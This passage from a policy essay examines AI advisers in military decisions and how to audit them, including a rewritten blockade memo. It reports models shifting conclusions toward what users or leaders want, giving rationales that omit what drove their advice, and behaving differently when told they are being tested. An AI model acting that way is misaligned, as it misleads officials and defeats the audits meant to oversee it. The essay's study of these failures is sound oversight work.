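Several of these formats resemble rules that American intelligence analysts follow. A mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs led Congress to demand standards for analysis (McMahon, 2024, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued these standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the director reapproved them in 2015 and 2023.

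ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets nine "tradecraft" standards, one of which requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including their age, motives and the possibility of deception. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, distinguishes sources that support a specific point from those that only give background, so that readers don't mistake a long reference list for evidence.

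Analysts must express uncertainty in fixed terms. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. They must also keep likelihood separate from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule by combining the two, and a hurried reader may remember only "high confidence" and "attack".

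Analysts must also separate reported information from assumptions and judgments, say what follows if an important assumption is wrong, and assess plausible alternatives. McMahon, an intelligence analyst who wrote the paper as a fellow at Harvard, gives the example of a surveillance report that might record that a suspect ran red lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street. A model that writes only that the suspect drove "evasively" has replaced the facts with an interpretation.

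| Requirement | What a model's memo can do | What still needs a person or other software |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the sources | Link each claim to a document | Confirm that the document supports the claim, and judge the source's motives |
| Express uncertainty | Use the fixed terms and keep confidence separate | Compare past forecasts with events, to learn whether "likely" has meant 55% to 80% |
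| Separate facts, assumptions and judgments | Label each sentence | Find the assumptions that the memo never mentions |
| Assess alternatives | List several, with evidence for and against | Notice a missing option |
| Explain changes from earlier judgments | Compare the new memo with the old one | Tell a change caused by new information from one caused by rerunning the model |
| Stay independent of policy preferences | Follow an instruction to be neutral | Keep the requester's preference out of the prompt |

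The requirement of independence may be the hardest to meet. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading models on data analysis. The models most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change it when the prompt pushed for a different one. An agency that buys the most capable model could therefore get the one most likely to fit its conclusions to what the agency's leaders want.

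The directive bars analysis shaped to advocate a policy, so taken literally, it rules out any intelligence product that recommends a blockade. Military planning staffs recommend courses of action, and the directive doesn't cover everything they write. But a chatbot can produce an intelligence assessment and a plan in the same answer, and the reader may not notice where one ends and the other begins.

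McMahon would amend the directive to require analysts to rely on independent judgment and explain their reasoning, whatever tool they used. He also wants AI tools to meet federal principles that require explanations to correctly reflect how the system produced its output. The experiments on faithfulness suggest that no current language model can be guaranteed to do this. A disclosure rule is easier to follow. Federal News Network reported in December 2024 that ODNI had standardised how agencies cite open-source data, including AI-powered services, and MeriTalk adds that the standard covers generative tools. Even so, the chatbot's role in the ship report was discovered only late.

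### A blockade memo, rewritten

Suppose that the state of Marra may be shipping missile parts to a militia that holds Port Sarn. Both places are invented. An AI adviser reads eleven documents and writes:

> **Recommendation: blockade Port Sarn.** Marra is clearly rearming the militia by sea. Three freighters have delivered missile parts since March, and a fourth will arrive within ten days. A blockade will completely sever this supply line and demonstrate resolve at a decisive moment. Marra has backed down under firm naval pressure. Delay would let the militia finish its coastal missile batteries, after which any operation would cost far more. A blockade is the only option that stops the shipments in time.

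This version draws on the same eleven documents and uses most of the formats above. The italicized words would be underlined links that open the source in the same window.

> An AI adviser wrote this draft, and a staff analyst has read every linked source. You may want to note which option you favour, and why, before you turn the page. Marra has likely (55–80%) sent missile parts to the militia by sea, but confidence is low because this judgment depends on one informant. Three freighters from Marra have docked since March (*port log*), and the informant reported seeing missile parts in crates from one of them (*report of 12 April*). The draft assumes that the other two ships carried the same cargo and that the fourth will too. If this is wrong, a blockade would stop mainly civilian goods.

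| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade the port | It would stop deliveries by sea. Marra withdrew under naval pressure in 2019 (*embassy cable*). | Marra fired on a patrol boat under similar pressure in 2022 (*navy report*). A road into the port would stay open (*satellite image*). |
| Inspect the fourth ship | It would show what the ship carries. | The crew may refuse, and Marra may send an escort. |
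| Watch and wait | It gives time to find a second source. | The militia could finish its batteries in about six weeks (*engineer's estimate*). |

> A second source on the cargo would change the judgment, as would a search that finds only civilian goods. The back page lists the adviser's choices in 100 runs with the options shuffled: the blockade 54 times, inspection 39 times and waiting 7 times.

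The biggest change is to the three deliveries, which the adviser originally stated as fact, although the file contains three dockings and one sighting of missile parts. The revision separates what a source reported from what the adviser assumed, so the official can see that most of the case depends on an assumption. It also replaces "clearly" with "likely", gives a range that the official can hold the adviser to, and adds a separate sentence on confidence, where the official can read that everything comes from one person.

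The original said that Marra backs down, which was true of 2019, but it left out 2022. A reader who checked it line by line would have found nothing false. The rewritten version includes both years, and its table adds the option of looking inside the next ship, which the original never mentioned to the official. The rewrite also drops "resolve" and "decisive" because they contained no information.

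The adviser preferred this option in 54 out of 100 runs, which contradicts the claim that it is "the only option". The count goes on the back page because it is a recommendation of a sort, and an official who sees it first may stop comparing the options. The note goes at the top for the same reason.

The rewritten memo is more than twice as long, and nobody has tested this combination of formats. Formats can interfere with each other. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations undid much of the benefit of sources. If I had to shorten the memo, I would drop the back page first and keep the split between reported and assumed facts, the links and the table of options.

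### Time, annoyance and respectable bad options

Some of these steps take officials very little time, though officers may object that a crisis leaves no time for any of them. Software can run the model 100 times in parallel, and staff can attach the links beforehand. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent about 30 seconds longer on a wrong answer when it came with sources and no explanation. Writing down a first choice takes perhaps a minute. Reading a second brief takes longer, and nobody should read one when a missile is in the air.

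Time pressure makes people rely more on AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts moved about halfway from their own assessment toward an AI's, and that the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. Dropping every safeguard when time is short would leave officials without any when they are most inclined to defer. A staff could instead agree on a minimum for emergencies, such as one line on what the judgment depends on and one on the best alternative.

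The complaint that people dislike extra steps is partly right. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that making people think first may curb overreliance but takes more effort, and busy staffs find ways around forms. But the dislike may be milder than designers fear. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people called the two-sided explanation helpful 72% of the time, compared with 83% for the one-sided argument. Cohen and colleagues' participants rated probabilities the clearest format for the visual puzzles.

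A format's popularity is a poor guide to how well it helps people judge advice. When participants in Palod and colleagues' study found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. An agency that chose its format by satisfaction survey would be selecting for whether readers feel they have understood.

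The objection to two-sided briefs is more serious, because giving every option the same space makes a reckless one look like a reasonable minority view. If someone adds "strike the port" to the table, the adviser will fluently fill in the column of evidence for it, and an official who would never have thought of a strike will have a paragraph in its favour.

The directive is a partial answer, because it calls for plausible alternatives and their likelihood, not equal treatment. The staff can limit the table to options that meet a minimum standard, such as being lawful and feasible with the ships at hand. The space given to evidence within the table should reflect its strength. Four weak points in favour of a strike shouldn't outweigh one decisive point against it, and giving each finding even a rough weight makes it harder to let that happen by accident.

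Someone still has to decide which options are plausible, and that person has considerable power over the outcome. With an ordinary one-sided memo, the model makes that choice without anyone seeing it.

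## How to audit an AI adviser

An audit of an AI adviser is a planned series of checks on its recommendations, its rationales and the people who read them. For example, auditors can change which country owns a port in a scenario and run the adviser again to see whether it recommends something else, which an official can't learn from reading a single memo. Auditors can test an adviser before a staff adopts it, check its output while the staff is using it, and review decisions afterwards. No armed force appears to have published a full audit of this kind, so the methods come mostly from experiments on models and from reports about targeting errors.

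### Before a staff adopts the adviser

An adviser consists of a model, its settings, its hidden instructions, the documents it can search and the template for its memos. A change to any of these can change the advice, so the auditor should test the whole package and record the exact version. When the supplier updates the model, someone has to repeat the tests.

| Test | What the auditor changes | What the output should do |
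|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Nothing | Recommend the same option nearly every time |
| Reworded prompts | The wording, but no facts | Stay the same |
| Swapped country names | The country | Change only for reasons that the rationale gives |
| Counterfactual test | One fact | If the recommendation changes, the rationale should name that fact |
| Leaning user | The opinion that a user expresses in conversation | Stay the same |

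An audit starts with repeated runs of the same prompt because the other tests need a baseline. If an adviser recommends a strike about half the time, two batches of 100 identical runs will differ by more than 14 percentage points about one time in twenty. A 10-point change after rewording could therefore easily be chance at that sample size. To test rewording, the auditor could give several analysts the same file and have each type the question in their own words, because the auditor's own paraphrases will probably be tidier than what a tired analyst types at night.

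Counterfactual tests should cover both the facts that the rationale cites and those it omits. If removing a cited fact doesn't change the recommendation, that fact may still have been a real reason for it. For example, suppose an adviser recommends a helicopter and cites a storm and a broken antenna, either of which would be enough. Removing only the storm changes nothing, even if the storm was a real reason. The auditor therefore has to remove reasons in combination. Five reasons make 32 combinations, or 3,200 runs at 100 runs each, which is a lot to do by hand but manageable with software.

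The last test needs whole conversations, because a model can respond very differently to an isolated prompt than to a person who has explained what they want, as ChatGPT-5.5 did with the lottery prize. The auditor writes two scripts that contain the same facts. In one, the user remarks early on that a strike looks unavoidable, and in the other, that a strike would be a mistake. Both users ask for a recommendation after five or six turns. If the adviser recommends a strike in 70% of conversations using the first script and 30% using the second, the user's opinion is affecting the recommendation, and a rationale that cites only the intelligence omits that influence. A second model can play the user in hundreds of these conversations, but some should involve real analysts, who argue less predictably.

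### A worked example with two allies

Suppose a rival's missile boats have fired on an ally's coastguard, and an AI adviser must recommend either striking the boats' base or escorting the ally's ships. The auditor runs the scenario 100 times with ally A and 100 times with ally B, changing only the name. The adviser recommends a strike 60 times for A and 38 times for B. In each batch, 5% of the rationales cite the ally's identity.

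difference = 60% − 38% = 22 points

standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 100) ≈ 6.9 points

95% interval = 22 ± 1.96 × 6.9 ≈ 8 to 36 points

The standard error measures how much the difference would vary if the auditor repeated the whole test. Since the interval excludes zero, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and the ally's name influences the decision in this scenario. The true effect could be modest or very large.

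For the total to move by 22 points, the recommendation must have depended on the ally's name in at least 22 of every 100 runs. Only five of every 100 rationales mentioned the ally's identity. Even if the name was decisive in all five, the adviser disclosed its influence in at most 5 of 22 such runs, or 23%. If the true difference is only 8 points, the maximum is about 60%. The rationales are therefore probably unfaithful in most of the runs where the name mattered, but the test can't identify which ones, so an official reading a single memo would know only that this adviser often leaves out the ally's influence.

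The difference may have a legitimate reason. Ally A might have a defence treaty that B lacks, for example. The auditor should count a rationale that cites "treaty obligations" as a disclosure, even if it doesn't name the country. If few rationales mention the treaty either, the auditor can give both allies the same treaty in the prompt and run the test again. If the difference disappears, the treaty caused it, and the memo should state this. If the difference remains, the model is responding to something else that it associates with the name.

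None of this shows whether a strike is the right choice for either ally. The interval also covers only one scenario, and more runs won't change that, so the next step is to try the names in other crises. Luck alone would rarely produce a gap of 22 points. But an auditor who swaps twenty pairs of names should expect about one pair to show a gap of 14 points or more even if names never matter, and can check that pair with fresh runs. Smaller effects take more runs to detect. Reliably detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, for example, takes about 385 runs for each name. That figure comes from the same formula used to set the number of officers for an experiment on rationales, though software runs are much easier to obtain than officers.

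### When a model knows it is being tested

These results apply to real use only if the adviser behaves there as it does in tests. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to act as a leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a full-scale war. The 32 scenarios combined high and low levels of five features. Each model judged each scenario ten times with an ordinary prompt and ten times with one extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values", for a total of 12,800 judgments.

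| | Ordinary prompt | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Average willingness to start the war | 20.7 | 7.3 |
| Models influenced most by the chance of success | 17 | 8 |
| Models influenced most by civilian casualties | 3 | 12 |
| Effect of a high chance of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Effect of high domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Effect of high civilian casualties | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Average willingness to go to war fell by 13.4 points (95% interval 10.7 to 16.2), and it fell in all 20 models. It dropped by 5.4 points in Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 26.8 to almost zero in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

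The last three rows give the size of each effect in standard deviations of a model's own scores, which adjusts for the scores bunching near zero. By that measure, the extra sentence did not reliably make models give more weight to civilians, since the rise from 0.81 to 0.88 could be chance. It mainly made them give less weight to the considerations in favour of war, and also to military deaths and economic costs.

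An auditor who told these models they were being tested would conclude that civilian casualties mattered most to the majority of them. A staff that used the models without telling them this would mostly get judgments driven by the chance of winning. The auditor's counterfactual tests would correctly identify what drove the models' judgments during the audit, but not what drove the judgments in the staff's memos.

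Chupilkin's prompt included a sentence telling the models that they were being tested, so they did not have to infer it. The sentence also mentions human values, and it may have worked as a plain instruction to be humane, much as a sentence about de-escalation made Mistral-7B less escalatory in the earlier wargame. A control such as "You are being tested for strategic skill" would help to separate the effect of mentioning a test from the effect of mentioning human values. The models answered in the role of a leader and gave only a number, so the experiment provides no evidence about rationales. It is strong evidence that one sentence can change both an answer and the factors that drive it, but weaker evidence about a model that infers, without being told, that it is being tested.

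Chupilkin recommends comparing openly announced tests with less obvious ones. For the less obvious test of an AI adviser, an analyst could submit old case files through the usual software, keeping their original format and spelling mistakes. A large gap between the results would suggest that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A small gap would offer only limited reassurance, because the model may have recognised both tests.

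Tools that read a model's internal activity might eventually get around this problem. They translate the numbers a model computes while it writes into readable text, so they could reveal a factor behind the advice that the rationale omits and the auditor never thought to vary. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has found a complete account of a model's mechanisms hard to reach, but is making progress on this kind of translation. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

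For now, an auditor can use these tools to decide what to test. If a tool suggests that the ally's name influenced a recommendation, the auditor can swap the name and see whether the recommendation changes. To use the tools, the auditor would need the supplier's help or a copy of the model, and an outside auditor may have neither.

### While the staff is using the adviser

Testing can show how often an adviser is wrong, but staff still need to check each memo. Asking the chatbot "are you sure?" is a poor check, since it may repeat its answer or change it for reasons unrelated to the facts. Staff should check the memo against sources outside the chat, starting with the claim that would change the decision if it were false. In the ship incident, that claim was about the cargo, so calling the port of origin would have been more useful than spending an hour on the report's reasoning.

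A second model can review the memo, but this is a weaker safeguard than it looks when both models read the same documents. Suppose 10 of 100 memos are wrong, five because a source was wrong and five because the adviser misread a correct source. A second model that catches 80% of the misreadings and none of the source errors will leave six wrong memos. Staff who expected it to catch 80% of all errors would think only two remained. The second model should assess the documents before it sees the memo, because the memo may influence it too.

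Both checks depend on a saved record. Chupilkin's log stored the time of each answer, the exact model and company that supplied it, the raw reply and a digital fingerprint of the prompt. A staff would also need to keep the full prompt, the hidden instructions, the documents the model retrieved, any later edits and the name of whoever forwarded the memo.

The audit record would also need to include the drafts that nobody forwarded. Suppose an adviser recommends a strike in 20% of runs. An analyst who favours a strike and asks five times has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one such recommendation. If the analyst deletes the other answers, the record will contain a single confident memo and no sign that the adviser usually advised against a strike. Analysts may avoid software that stores every draft, particularly if their superiors can read the drafts, so access should probably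 be limited to the auditors.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The case concerns targeting software rather than a strategic memo, but it is the best-documented example of checks failing between a database and a decision.

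An analyst had noticed the error years earlier and recorded changes to the building in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the site several times, but nobody updated the entry that listed it as a military facility. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, but it's unclear whether anyone ordered it. Three people told CNN that officials also ignored repeated warnings, built into the targeting platform, to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

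Accounts of the software's role differ. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that officials on the inquiry thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Bloomberg later reported, according to EconoTimes, that the Maven Smart System had recommended the school as a target, and that some personnel at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, trusted its recommendations too much. These accounts are compatible, because people left the wrong entry in the database and the software could turn it into a recommendation within minutes. All of them rest largely on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October.

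An officer who checked the recommendation against the target database would have found that they agreed, because the recommendation could have come from an outdated entry in that database. A useful check had to use other sources. Albergotti reports that newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, and that public information placed a school at the site. Reviewers who had only the old data had little reason to doubt the target.

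Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, lists the main ones. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. The targeting process uses more open-source information, and staff follow stricter procedures when refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct an outdated entry in the official database.

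The changes do more to fix the missing information than the ignored warnings. If CNN's sources are right, officers already had alerts and overrode them, so more alerts could give them more to override. An audit of the new version should count how often it flags a real error and how often staff then act on the flag. Nobody has published either figure. Staffing matters too. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the school, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, from The Public's Radio, adds that Defense Secretary Hegseth had sharply reduced the office that Congress created to prevent such strikes.

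### Auditing the readers

An exercise can test whether officers notice bad advice. The organisers mix recommendations they know to be wrong with correct ones, present them all in the format staff normally see, and record what officers do with each. They should plant errors only in exercises, because an error in a live operation could kill someone, and they should reveal the errors at the end.

The organisers have to report how often officers follow wrong advice beside how often they reject right advice. Suppose two units each receive 40 wrong recommendations and 160 right ones:

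| | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 160 (7.5%) |
| Unit B | 2 of 40 (5%) | 64 of 160 (40%) |

Unit B rejects two-fifths of the good advice, and some of that advice may have been to hold fire. The first column alone doesn't show this, so it makes unit B look far safer. Unit B follows six fewer wrong recommendations but rejects 52 more right ones, so it does better overall only if following wrong advice is about nine times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

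Forty planted errors are still a small sample. The true rate for unit A could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%, so a commander shouldn't rank units on small differences. Officers will probably be more on guard when one recommendation in five is wrong than when one in fifty is, so an exercise with the higher error rate may make them look more careful than they are at work.

After Minab, some of the planted cases should include a warning that the underlying data is old. The organisers could vary the time available to see when officers start clicking past the warning. Other cases could leave the deciding fact out of the rationale but keep it in the file, to test whether officers read anything beyond the memo.

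### After the decision

Near misses are easier to learn from than the disasters that usually prompt reviews, because nobody has died and fewer people have a reason to hide the records. In the ship incident, an auditor with the saved prompt could run it again 100 times. If the model misidentified the cargo three times, the analyst was unlucky. If it did so 90 times, other analysts who asked similar questions have probably received the same mistake, and someone needs to find their reports.

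The auditor would then trace the report upwards to find out who knew that a chatbot had helped write it, what each person checked, and who finally doubted it. Finding out who doubted it may be the most useful, since whatever prompted that doubt could become a routine check.

Auditors should also review a random sample of decisions that seem to have gone well. A staff can make a good decision for a bad reason, and a strike can hit the wrong building without anyone reporting it. If reviewers find no errors in *n* random cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, or 3% for a sample of 100. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports 13,500 US strikes in Iran, almost all of them supported by Maven. An error rate of 3% would mean errors in about 400 of those strikes.

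The reviewer needs independence from the command under review and control over the report. The Pentagon gave the Minab inquiry to a general outside Central Command, but members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections. Other staffs with the same software could have used the findings in the meantime.

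### Who has to check a rationale?

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy comes closest to identifying the problem. It calls on states to train the personnel who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. It also calls for defence personnel to be able to audit the methods, data and documentation behind these systems. Although much of the declaration concerns weapons, this wording is broad enough to cover an officer who reads a model's advice. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and training people who read a rationale doesn't test whether it gives the real reasons for the advice.

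The main American policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A chatbot that recommends a blockade is not a weapon system, so the directive does not cover it. Targeting software is a closer case, because the directive covers weapons that identify and rank targets for an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Under that definition, the directive would cover much more software, but probably not an AI-written memo to a president.

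A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2023 version in August, and no new text appears to have come out since. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that responsibility for lawful use rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". That settles who is to blame after an error, but the operator may have no way to test the model beforehand.

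The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require autonomous weapons and related military AI to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require realistic operational tests. It would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to target one. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version that the full House passed with the Senate committee's, so none of this was law in mid-October.

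The proposed records would help an auditor considerably if they included the prompt and every draft. But if suppliers are only required to record the system's "logic", they could comply by saving the model's written explanation, which is the rationale the auditor is supposed to check.

Statements by the United States and China set a lower standard. Their 2024 agreement on human control covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the advice behind it. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this. China said in its own account, described in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), that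 the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". An official who approved an AI-written memo without reading it would arguably comply with all of these statements.

American intelligence agencies must evaluate their finished analysis against the tradecraft standards in Directive 203. Their reviewers can check whether a memo describes its sources and considers alternatives, but a memo can meet every standard without disclosing that the ally's name decided the recommendation. None of these public rules requires anyone to test a rationale for faithfulness. Testing is left to any analyst, supplier or commander who chooses to do it, and suppliers have a stake in the result.

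The Pentagon's office for operational testing would be a natural choice to run the audits, since the Senate draft already makes it responsible for testing covered systems. It is independent of the units that use the software and the companies that sell it. However, the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The test with two allies takes only 200 runs, so computing would cost little, but the office would need people who can design such tests, access to the exact version each staff uses, and the authority to keep an adviser out of service until it passes.
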